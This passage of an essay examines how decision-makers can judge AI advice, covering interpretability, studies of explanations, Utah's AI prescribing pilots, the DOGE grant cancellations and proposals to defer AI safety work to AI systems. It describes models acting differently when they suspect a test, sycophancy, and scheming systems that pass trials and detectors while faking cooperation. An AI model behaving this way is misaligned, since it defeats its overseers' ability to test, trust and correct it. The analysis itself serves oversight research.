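Researchers can also look inside the model. As it works, a language model produces long lists of numbers called *activations*, which contain a lot of information but which people cannot read directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a set of activations in words and a second copy to reconstruct the original numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction.

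The method is like testing a witness's description of a face by giving it to a sketch artist who has never seen the person. If the sketch looks like the person, the description must contain real information about the face. But the description could still mislead other readers if the witness and the artist had come to use "cheerful" to mean "with a wide nose". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. But they found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked important cases by other methods.

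Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found signs that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. This matters when judging an adviser's record, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Exame reports that in a November study by OpenAI, six models wrote that they suspected a test in 57 to 84 per cent of attempts at one test, but in only 5 to 24 per cent of the episodes examined from real use of a coding tool. The true rates could be higher if some models also suspect tests without writing it down.

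In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic explains why the company's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, changed its priorities. The team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms completely, but now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models may do more of their thinking without showing it in their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve and use monitoring that inspects a model's activations directly.

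For a principal, these tools are more like a medical examination of the adviser than an explanation. A specialist might report that a model's activity showed signs of flattery while it was advising on a tax cut, and a minister could use that report without understanding activations. But the specialist needs access to the model's internals, which the developer controls, and the minister has to trust both the specialist and another model's translation.

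### What explanations do to the people who read them

Even a faithful explanation can do harm if it makes people accept bad advice. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes research in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed innovation proposals with an AI system's help. The results suggest that people may make worse decisions when the system explains its recommendations than when it only states them. Similarly, Recchia and colleagues found that people who checked GPT-4's arguments became more confident in its wrong answers.

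*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) suggests why visible reasoning might lead readers to defer. Phrases such as "on reconsidering the evidence, I revise that assumption" resemble human deliberation, so readers think of the system as a mind that can reason. That isn't enough to make them defer, since a stranger can reason too, and most people wouldn't let a stranger calculate their medicine dose. But if readers also believe that AI is cleverer or better informed than they are, it seems worth deferring to. They may then assume that a system good at one task is good at others.

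Lack and colleagues conclude, from an argument rather than an experiment, that people should stop asking models for reasons and that training in the use of AI should warn against it. This advice goes too far, because a reason that names something the principal can check is useful whatever produced it, as Elasky and colleagues found when AI judges followed up a critic's specific objections. The warning applies better to reasons that the principal cannot check.

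*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested how advice affects people who know the subject. The researchers asked 228 critical care physicians how to treat patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Each physician saw up to six difficult cases, with AI advice on all but one. The researchers varied how much of the decision the advice left to the physician. Five sepsis experts had rated the possible treatments beforehand.

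| What physicians saw | Chose a best treatment | Would have done so by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues did best with a single recommendation, although the researchers had thought that less prescriptive advice might keep physicians from relying on it too much. Only the single recommendation's lead over the list of options to avoid was statistically clear, and its lead over no advice could be due to chance. When the recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a similar treatment instead, for instance by changing the amount of fluid, and those similar treatments were much more often among the best. Some physicians wrote that the advice had made them think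 again about the patient, while those who saw several options complained that the suggestions conflicted.

The experiment shows how people can benefit from unexplained advice, though it didn't test explanations. The physicians used a mediocre recommendation as a starting point for their own reasoning. A minister who knows nothing about sepsis couldn't do this, because it takes medical knowledge to see that the recommended treatment is slightly wrong and in which direction.

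### Right advice for the wrong reasons

An adviser can recommend what the principal wants for reasons the principal rejects, or the opposite for reasons the principal shares. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested which people prefer. They first measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire. Each participant then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for the family, with replies from three AI advisers. For someone who put close relationships above achievement, the replies about the promotion would be like these:

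- Keep the family time, because being present is how you care for your children.
- Keep the family time, because refusing now leaves you free for a bigger offer later.
- Take the promotion, because the extra money is how you will care for your children.

Participants most often wanted to consult the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision. It received 40 per cent of the choices, about ten percentage points more than the adviser that matched only their decision and eight more than the one that matched both. This preference weakened when they considered giving the advisers new tasks. Only 12 per cent wanted to consult none of the three, compared with 38 per cent who wanted none of them to act on their behalf.

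These dilemmas have no correct answers, so the experiment can't show that anyone chose badly. Participants may have wanted to hear a view they hadn't considered. But the result is worrying for a leader whose AI system has learned the leader's values, because the system can make almost any recommendation attractive by defending it in terms of those values.

An adviser's reasons also help you predict what it will recommend next. The adviser that wants you free for a bigger offer will probably tell you to give up the family time when that offer comes. This doesn't matter if you only take its advice about this one promotion, but if you let it manage your career, you need to know whether the reasons it gives are faithful.

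### People who would rather not see the reasons

In *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), the economist Alex Chan studied whether people want explanations at all. Participants, who numbered 2,512 according to *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026), acted as loan officers for a private American lender making real $10,000 loans. Each saw pairs of unemployed borrowers. In each pair, an AI system had rated one borrower's chance of default as below 10 per cent and the other's as above 90. Participants could follow the system and fund only the safer loan, or override it and fund both. They could also choose whether to see its predictions and its explanations.

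Chan paid some participants a fixed bonus of $0.50 and the others $1.00 if the loan was repaid. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80 per cent of all participants looked at the predictions, but only about 45 per cent looked at the explanations when they had the chance. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* reports that participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to want the prediction and 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The difference faded when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' race and gender.

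They seem to have been avoiding evidence that the system had marked a borrower down for their race or gender. When an explanation showed this, participants were 7.4 points more likely to approve both loans. Someone who doesn't look at the explanation can follow the profitable recommendation with a clearer conscience. When Chan let other people penalise participants who had accepted biased recommendations, they set penalties 51 per cent higher for those who had chosen not to find out about the bias.

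A decision-maker may have plenty of explanations available and use none of them. This could easily happen in government, where a minister who has announced a policy might read a favourable forecast without asking what assumptions it rests on.

In a second experiment, Chan removed the question of fairness and found that people still undervalue explanations, though for a more innocent reason. Participants were told that an AI system had labelled a loan as high-risk, perhaps because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay to learn whether the unemployment was the cause. They then learned that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate, and named a price again.

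The explanation should now be worth more, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a loan gains 1 if the borrower repays and loses 2 otherwise, and there is an even chance that the gap caused the warning. If the borrower had been dismissed, the chance of repayment might be 30 per cent whatever caused the warning, so the officer should refuse the loan with or without the explanation, which is therefore worth nothing. If the borrower had been studying, the chance of repayment might be 90 per cent if only the gap caused the warning, and 30 per cent if something else did. Without the explanation, the officer expects to lose 0.2 by lending and so refuses. With it, the officer can lend in the first case, where the expected gain is 0.7, and refuse in the second. The two cases are equally likely, so the explanation is worth half of 0.7, or 0.35.

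Chan's participants lowered their price by 25.6 per cent, and raised it by 23.7 per cent only after someone had guided them through the logic. Explanations are especially valuable to a principal who knows something the adviser doesn't, because they show whether that fact matters. For example, a minister who knows that a trade agreement is about to be signed needs to find out whether the export forecast assumed no agreement.

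### Whether a good record is enough

Some philosophers think a principal can be justified in trusting a system without understanding its reasons. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended this view for computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), calling it *computational reliabilism*. A climate simulation involves too many steps for anyone to follow. They argue that people may still trust its results if the process that produced them is reliable, meaning that it usually gives true answers. The idea comes from Goldman's 1979 theory of justified belief. People are justified in believing what they see, for example, although most couldn't explain how eyesight works.

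Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. Its builders can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match the world. They can also vary the assumptions to see whether the results hold up, look at the past successes and failures of similar simulations, and draw on the expert knowledge that went into the model. None of this requires anyone to understand a particular result step by step.

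An old objection to Goldman's theory comes from the philosopher Laurence BonJour, who in 1980 imagined a man named Norman. Norman is a reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence that he is. He comes to believe that the President is in New York. The belief is true and comes from a reliable process, but it seems irrational for Norman to hold it. The example suggests that a principal needs a reliable adviser and also evidence that the adviser is reliable. In practice, this does little to weaken computational reliabilism, since Durán and Formanek's four sources provide such evidence.

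The *generality problem* is more serious for a principal. An answer belongs to many classes at once, and a system may be reliable in one and unreliable in another. Suppose an AI adviser is right 98 per cent of the time on ordinary questions, nine-tenths of the total, and 68 per cent of the time on unusual ones. Its overall record is 95 per cent. Suppose also that a minister is considering a project that gains 1 if the advice is right and loses 9 if it is wrong. A minister who relies on the overall record expects to gain 0.5, but if the question is an unusual one, the minister should expect to lose 2.2.

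Sivaraman and colleagues found a real case of this when they tested their sepsis system on the records of 6,928 patients. By their method, the system's recommendations were clearly better overall than the original doctors' decisions. But for patients whose possible treatments varied widely, the ones for whom a doctor would most have wanted a second opinion, that advantage disappeared, and the system may even have done worse than the doctors.

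A reliabilist can answer that the principal should look at the adviser's record for the right class of question. That is good advice, but someone has to decide which class is right, which takes some understanding of the subject and of what the system does. Lack and colleagues require about this much understanding, holding that a system has legitimate authority for a task if its user sufficiently understands what it can and can't do. For example, a researcher may have it summarise a set of articles, knowing that it won't detect whether an important one is missing.

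Lack and colleagues mention the more demanding view that patients can't give informed consent unless they know step by step how an AI system reached its conclusion. That seems too strict, because patients consent to operations without knowing how their surgeon reached a diagnosis, and couldn't follow most of the steps if they were told. Lange's worry about a doctor who has a conclusion but no grounds for it is narrower, and depends on what the doctor will have to do next.

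When a decision comes up often and its results are soon known, an adviser's good record is usually enough. If a hospital has checked a system's readings of 50,000 similar scans against later diagnoses, an explanation of its next reading adds little. Reasons matter more for a decision like Churchill's, which had no record of similar cases. But they don't have to be the reasons that actually led to the advice. Tizard could test Lindemann's arithmetic without knowing why Lindemann believed in bombing, and a proof checker can verify an AI system's proof regardless of how the system found it.

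Faithfulness matters when the adviser may have aims of its own, since it could then choose sound arguments that support those aims. It also matters when the principal owes someone else the reason for a decision. Suppose a bank's AI system turns down an applicant because of her postcode but gives her debts as the reason. She spends two years paying them off and applies again, and the system turns her down again. The system may predict repayment very accurately, and the bank may profit from following it, but she was still denied the chance to dispute the real reason.

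## Arranging the decision so that a wrong choice can be survived

A principal who has weighed two advisers' records, interests and reasons will often still be unsure which of them is right, and has to act anyway. The more believable adviser doesn't necessarily have the better plan. Suppose a minister gives adviser A a 60 per cent chance of being right and adviser B a 40 per cent chance. The minister can carry out A's plan, carry out B's, or run a limited trial:

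| Option | Result if A is right | Result if B is right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's plan | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| B's plan | −5 | 8 | 0.2 |
| Limited trial | 6 | −2 | 2.8 |

A is more likely to be right, but A's plan is the worst choice because it does so much damage if B is right. Deciding whom to believe therefore doesn't settle what to do. The trial is the best option if the minister thinks A is anywhere from about 48 to 82 per cent likely to be right, so the minister doesn't have to settle whether the figure is 55 or 75.

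The payoffs are a bigger worry, because they usually come from the advisers too, and A may deny that the plan could lose 20. The minister can ask B how large the loss from A's plan would be if B is right, and then work out how wrong that figure would have to be to change the decision. Here A's plan beats the trial only if the loss is below 8. Comparing expected values also relies on the principal being able to bear the worst result. If a loss of 20 would ruin the country, no later success could make up for it, which is a further reason to avoid A's plan.

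### What waiting is worth

If the minister could learn for certain who was right before choosing, the expected value would rise by 6.4, from 2.8 to 9.2 (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8). Real inquiries are less reliable. One that identifies the right adviser 80 per cent of the time would raise the expected value by 2.36, to 5.16, since the minister would then follow whichever adviser it favoured. If each month of delay reduces the expected value by 0.5, the minister should wait for the result if it takes four months, but not if it takes five.

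An inquiry that is right only 60 per cent of the time would not help here, even if it were free and instant. Its result would move the minister's confidence in A to either 69 or 50 per cent, and the trial is the best option in both cases. Ministers can avoid a lot of pointless delay by asking, before they order a study, what they would do after each possible finding.

The table leaves out the information a trial produces. If the trial shows which adviser is right, the minister can then adopt that adviser's plan in full. For this to work, the trial has to resemble the full plan, and any harm has to appear while it is still small. Churchill might have learned from bombing one German town how many houses a ton of bombs destroys, but very little about whether bombing dozens of towns would break a country's spirit. Some decisions, such as leaving a treaty, can't be tried on a small scale.

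### Institutions for arbiters who are not experts

The political scientist Alexander George proposed *multiple advocacy* in 1972 for presidents making foreign policy. Officials who disagree argue their cases in front of the president, and a neutral "custodian" strengthens the weaker side if necessary, for example with more staff or information. George thought this would work only if the advocates were roughly equal in influence, competence and information, the president took part, and there was enough time for a real debate. The 1942 dispute did not meet the first condition, because only Lindemann had a Cabinet seat.

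Gerald Ford's Economic Policy Board probably came closest to George's design. Roger Porter later described it as a success, though he had been its executive secretary and so was not a neutral witness. But the board ended with Ford's presidency, because nothing obliges a president to hear both sides. Multiple advocacy also doesn't make the president better at judging technical arguments. It may help a non-expert mainly by filling in a table like the minister's, since each side has good reason to point out the damage the other's plan would do if it went wrong.

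In 1967 Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist and engineer, proposed taking factual questions away from politicians and giving them to what became known as a *science court*. Scientists on each side of a public dispute would present evidence and cross-examine each other before judges who were scientists from other fields. The judges would publish findings of fact and leave the policy to elected leaders. The facts would then be judged by people who at least understand statistics and experiments, rather than by complete novices.

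In 1976 a presidential task force recommended an experiment with a science court, but no government ever set up a permanent one. In 1977 Rudy Perpich, the governor of Minnesota, offered a science court to farmers who feared that a high-voltage power line would harm their health. The farmers also wanted to argue about whether the line was needed, and the two sides never agreed on terms. Kantrowitz was right that facts and values are different, but the people in a dispute may see no point in settling only the facts. A verdict can also mislead a leader if it leaves out how sure the judges are. If they found for adviser A without adding that they were only 60 per cent sure, a minister might adopt A's plan and expect to gain 10.

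Ordinary courts can't refuse to decide. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families claimed that Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, had caused their children's birth defects. The US Supreme Court told federal trial judges to admit scientific testimony only if they found it reliable. It suggested asking whether the method had been tested and peer reviewed, how often it gives wrong results, and whether specialists generally accept it. Chief Justice William Rehnquist feared that this would turn judges into amateur scientists. When the case returned to the lower court, it excluded the families' experts and the families lost.

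Rehnquist had a point. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges and reported in 2001 that only about one in twenty clearly understood error rates or falsifiability. The judges did much better on peer review and general acceptance, which depend on what other scientists think. In practice, then, lay judges applying much of the *Daubert* test may fall back on experts' credentials and how many scientists agree.

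In 1998, the legal philosopher Scott Brewer doubted that a lay judge or juror can ever be justified in choosing between two qualified scientists who contradict each other. Both have good credentials, and assessing what they say takes scientific training that the judge or juror lacks. A choice made without justification is arbitrary, however carefully the judge or juror listens, and Brewer thought it denied the losing side what he called "intellectual due process". He proposed giving such decisions to people who have both legal authority and scientific training.

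Goldman is more hopeful than Brewer about what a novice can learn from indirect evidence. But even if Brewer is right, courts have a safeguard, because they fix in advance what happens when doubt remains. In most civil cases the claimant wins if the claim is more likely true than not, while a criminal court convicts only if the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, jurors should convict only when they are more than 90 per cent sure. Expert evidence that leaves jurors 60 per cent sure can therefore be enough for a civil claim but not for a conviction. The standard of proof limits the harm jurors do if their estimate is wrong, though it doesn't tell them how to arrive at that estimate.

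### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has set up limited trials for AI systems. Its Office of AI Policy can relax a rule for one company's product for up to 12 months, extend the arrangement twice, and end it at any time. On 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health began prescribing acne treatments in Utah without a doctor's visit. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), it can prescribe only eight medicines, all applied to the skin. A physician reviews every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400, the system sends prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them afterwards. After the 500th patient, a physician checks only a sample.

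How much these reviews can detect depends mainly on how rare the mistakes are. The table assumes that each patient has one prescription, that mistakes occur at random, and that the physician recognises every mistake.

| Prescriptions checked | Chance of seeing an error if 1 in 100 is wrong | Chance of seeing an error if 1 in 1,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |
| 1,200 | almost 100% | 70% |

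If a system gives one patient in 1,000 a dangerous prescription, it will more likely than not get through its first 500 patients without giving one. Even if reviewers find no mistakes in the first 100, the true error rate could be as high as 3 per cent.

Sources differ on the last stage. HealthDay describes monthly checks of at least 10 per cent of prescriptions, while KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes weekly ones. Such checks can reveal that a system has got generally worse, but they will often miss rare disasters. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and a physician checks 100 of them. If a faulty software update raises the error rate from 1 to 5 per cent, the physician should find about five mistakes instead of one, which is probably enough to show that something is wrong. But with monthly checks, about 50 patients may have received a wrong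 prescription by then, so weekly checks would be safer. If the fault instead affects one patient in 1,000, the physician would need about seven months of these samples to have an even chance of seeing it once.

That is tolerable for acne cream, which may cause redness or peeling. As a general rule, the state is less willing to test a use the more harm a wrong answer would do and the harder that harm would be to undo, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This follows the reasoning of the payoff table and makes more sense than setting one accuracy standard for every use. Patients also report on their skin every week, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. These reports cover all patients rather than a sample, and a patient needs no medical training to see that a rash is getting worse.

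An earlier pilot shows that reviewers' findings can be hard to interpret. Since late 2025, an AI system from Doctronic has recommended whether to renew existing prescriptions in Utah. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the pilot covered 192 drugs and that physicians would review the system's decisions for the first 250 patients in advance. That is little more than one patient per drug, so the system could have passed based on how it handled blood pressure pills, with little evidence about how it handled antidepressants. The state now requires the system to complete 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines before that group can move to lighter review. It has also dropped two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

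Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the system's recommendations to renew in the first five months. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. A State of Utah presentation adds that reviewers agreed with the system about as often as with one another. This is reassuring, but it also means that the agreement rate is a poor way to detect a small increase in dangerous mistakes. If competent doctors disagree with good recommendations 9 per cent of the time, a system that makes one extra dangerous mistake in every 100 cases will produce about 10 per cent disagreement. Detecting that difference reliably would take more than 6,000 reviews. Utah learned more by examining each disagreement, and found that most involved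 only mild risks.

Some harm also appears too late for any review of prescriptions to catch. The Utah Medical Board (2026) protested that the state had not consulted it about Doctronic, and argued that patients who keep renewing a medicine without a proper assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Each renewal might look reasonable by itself. Nolla did meet with the board before starting, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

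### What human review costs

Staged oversight depends on someone having time to review. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because, after budget cuts, "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Simple arithmetic supports him, since an agency whose AI systems produce 10,000 pieces of work a day needs more than 60 full-time reviewers if each piece takes three minutes to check.

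Rojas wanted to give AI agents minimal privileges and a minimal role, watch the networks continuously, and let agents run without human involvement only where the agency had analysed the risks and isolated its systems. This approach limits what an AI system can do instead of checking what it does. It suits a program that sorts files, because someone can restore the files. It protects a decision-maker much less from bad advice, since an adviser with no system access can still persuade a minister to close the wrong hospital.

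Even an agency with enough reviewers may benefit little from them. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues from his own experiments that systems which give people direct answers increase reliance over time, and that people who have come to rely on them miss even obvious errors. If so, reviewers will be most alert during Nolla's first 100 patients, when a physician sees everything anyway, and least alert later, when the samples are small. A reviewer who catches only half of the mistakes in 100 cases finds about as many as a perfect reviewer would find in 50. An agency that can't check every case would do better to have rested people check fewer cases properly, and to pick more of the unusual ones.

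### Who answers for advice that somebody adopted

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. Two young employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body, drove the cancellations, and neither had experience judging humanities research. One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He didn't define DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) or know how ChatGPT would interpret it. ChatGPT's answers counted against a whaling museum that wanted an "inclusive" exhibition, and against a history of how the plastics industry had influenced building codes.

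Judge Colleen McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, held that the grant cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal power to make them. The government had suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon compared this to a lawyer who files invented citations and pleads, "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT." DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reasoning.

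Under the ruling, people are responsible for the advice they adopt, whatever produced it. The case doesn't establish how carefully officials must check AI advice when their purpose is lawful, because cancelling grants for their viewpoint would have been just as unlawful if Fox had sorted them by hand. McMahon also wondered whether ChatGPT had supplied reasons because it inferred that Fox wanted them. That is plausible given what is known about sycophancy, but nobody tested it.

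Unlike Fox, the endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, received lists of grants with a reason next to each, and nobody told him that many of the reasons came from ChatGPT. He still noticed that some made no sense and asked DOGE to let those grants continue. A decision-maker who doesn't know where advice came from can't judge how much to rely on it, so staff should at least label its source.

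Courts can order a government to undo a cancellation, but not all of its effects. On 7 May 2026, 13 months after the cancellations, McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing them, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. By then one scholar had lost a fellowship that depended on the money. Others said they had arranged leave from their jobs because their grants required it. If DOGE had started with 20 cancellations and given the recipients a month to reply, it might have heard about the whaling museum before it had done most of the damage. (It was in a hurry by choice. One of the two employees testified that they invented pressure from above to make McDonald move faster.)

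*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) concludes that agencies should use language models only as far as accountable officials can meaningfully check the work. This would have prevented the affair, since anyone who read the grant applications could have seen the mistakes, but it is harder to follow as a general rule. If an agency has economists, they can check an AI system's economics for a minister who can't. If it has none, Ascher's rule forbids the minister to use the system in the cases where advice is most needed. Applied to people, the same rule would forbid asking a human expert whom nobody at the agency could check.

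Utah decides in advance who is responsible for the AI's mistakes. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, and the company must self-insure or buy insurance against its AI's errors and can't use its terms of service to escape liability. A harmed patient therefore has someone to sue, and the company has a financial reason to be careful. But a physician who has read 100 of the 1,000 prescriptions that carry their name is taking responsibility for the system more than for individual decisions, which is reasonable only if the physician can also stop the system.

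### Handing over the management of AI risk

The largest decision of this kind would be to let AI systems manage the risks that come from AI. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research, 2026) considers how to do this as safely as possible. By "deferring", Greenblatt mostly means delegating. AI systems would do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, guarding against outside threats such as less careful developers, and making strategic decisions.

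Greenblatt argues that developers will find it increasingly hard to avoid deferring to AI systems, because people who insist on making every decision themselves will fall behind those who don't, and because *control*, which means keeping an AI system from causing a disaster even if it tries to, will stop working once systems are capable enough. He thinks full deference is probably the best strategy left if there is very little time, though he doesn't defend this view in the post. He says that deference would carry huge risks and that gaining more time would be far better.

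Greenblatt treats deference as a matter of degree. In *partial* deference, people might let AI systems do safety research that is hard to check while keeping strategy for themselves, or rely on the systems for some tasks and keep them under control on others. In *full* deference, the systems do everything, and nobody could stop them if they were hostile. He expects developers to defer partially before they defer fully, because human work will eventually be too slow to matter.

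For full deference to go well, he thinks the first systems to take over would have to meet demanding conditions:

- They are not *scheming*, that is, secretly working against people while pretending to cooperate.
- They are *corrigible*, meaning that they accept correction and shutdown through official channels, are honest with the people in charge, and don't manipulate them.
- They are about as good as the best human experts at safety research, forecasting and strategy, and they really apply that ability where nobody can check the result.
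- They stay this way through work that would take people decades, as they learn more about their situation and influence one another.

He would hand over to systems only slightly more capable than the minimum needed, because smarter ones are more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. He argues that a smarter system would save little time compared with the months people will need to make the handover safe, even if it then worked 500 times as fast as a person rather than 20.

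Greenblatt hopes that the first systems won't have to be perfect. In what he calls a "Basin of Good Deference", systems that start out good enough use their abilities to make their successors more trustworthy, and those successors do the same. If each generation has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault, 50 generations have only about a 60 per cent chance of avoiding one. If each generation instead halves that chance for the next, the total risk stays at or below about 2 per cent. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but less sure how easy it is to enter. If the systems get a good start, which is the hard part, and have about a month's lead over less careful rivals, he guesses that they would have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks.

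Deciding when to hand over is another version of the waiting problem. Greenblatt compares what more human preparation would add with what the AI systems could do in the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that a handover today would have a 70 per cent chance of going well, that one, two or three months of preparation would raise this to 75, 78 or 80 per cent, and that each month brings a 3 per cent chance that a rival causes a catastrophe first. The overall chance of success is then 70 per cent today, 72.8 after one month, 73.4 after two and 73.0 after three, so the developer would do best to wait two months. Nobody knows the real numbers, and Greenblatt says he is very uncertain how anyone would estimate them. He also allows that, with almost no time left, it could make sense to defer to systems that are probably scheming.

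### Objections to handing over

Lange's conditions for withholding deference would rule out the plan, because nobody can have validated a system at managing an event that has never happened. Greenblatt would rely on behavioural tests, but he concedes that these must carry over to tasks nobody could check, on a scale nobody has tried, and that some of the actions are too dangerous to rehearse even once. His post mostly assumes that developers have already ruled out scheming by other means, which is a very large assumption. A limited trial helps a principal because a bad plan does visibly worse in it than a good one, but a scheming system would behave well throughout the trial, so its good behaviour would not be evidence against scheming.

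Commercial pressure won't solve this, as Greenblatt points out, because a scheming system looks at least as good to customers as an honest one. He also foresees political trouble. A company may deny that it is deferring to its systems, and so never prepare to do it well. It may train a system not to say that the company has been reckless, or ask for advice and then ignore a recommendation to slow down.

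In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer proposed a related way to hand alignment work over to AI systems. Critics asked how people who can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones could train a system to produce good ones. If the judges reward whatever they find convincing, the system will learn to be convincing. Clymer answered that developers could move in small steps. They would first build a system that faithfully imitates a top researcher doing three months of work. Copies of that system would then build and check one that imitates six months of work, and so on up to decades. Because each step is small, he argued, a system that behaves faithfully at one step is unlikely to behave very differently at the next unless it has been faking. People would mainly need to make sure that the first systems aren't faking.

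Some critics argued that even the first step fails, because ten people with three months each can't always do what one person can do in six. Some work has to happen in order, and a lot gets lost at each handover. Clymer accepted that the scheme was inefficient and said he had meant it only to show how trust could survive many handovers. In practice, he expected developers to train systems mostly on tasks with checkable answers. That raises again the doubt about whether good work on those tasks carries over to tasks that can't be checked, which is also the main limit of any adviser's track record.

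The sharpest disagreement was about what to do when a developer catches a system planning to deceive. Training the system until the warning signs disappear may only teach it to hide them. One suggestion was to keep the detector out of training, discard any system that fails, and build a new one by a different method. If half of all methods produce schemers, and the detector catches 90 per cent of schemers and never flags an honest system, only about 9 per cent of the systems that pass will be schemers. But if every available method produces schemers, one in ten will still pass, so a developer who keeps trying will end up with one that passes after about ten attempts. The suggestion is much better than training against the detector, but it only helps if some of the methods produce honest systems.

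Another objection concerns whose judgement the systems should have, given that experts on AI risk disagree so much. Greenblatt thinks the judgement of thoughtful researchers would probably be good enough despite this, perhaps with systems that combine several ways of reasoning. A commenter on the forum version, *How do we more safely defer to AIs*, replied that experts evidently don't believe in combining views, since each acts on their own view. Greenblatt said he had allowed for biases of this kind, but agreed that companies might well prefer systems that reason as they do. He also notes that human researchers would bring the same disagreements to the work, so the objection isn't a reason to leave the work to them.

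Greenblatt doubts that the requirements for safe deference would be much lower if people kept the few biggest decisions and took the AI systems' advice on those. A leader who makes the final choice but knows the options only from the systems' account still depends on that account being honest and competent. Keeping the choice protects such a leader mainly when one of the options is to stop and the leader can recognise a reason to stop without the systems' help.
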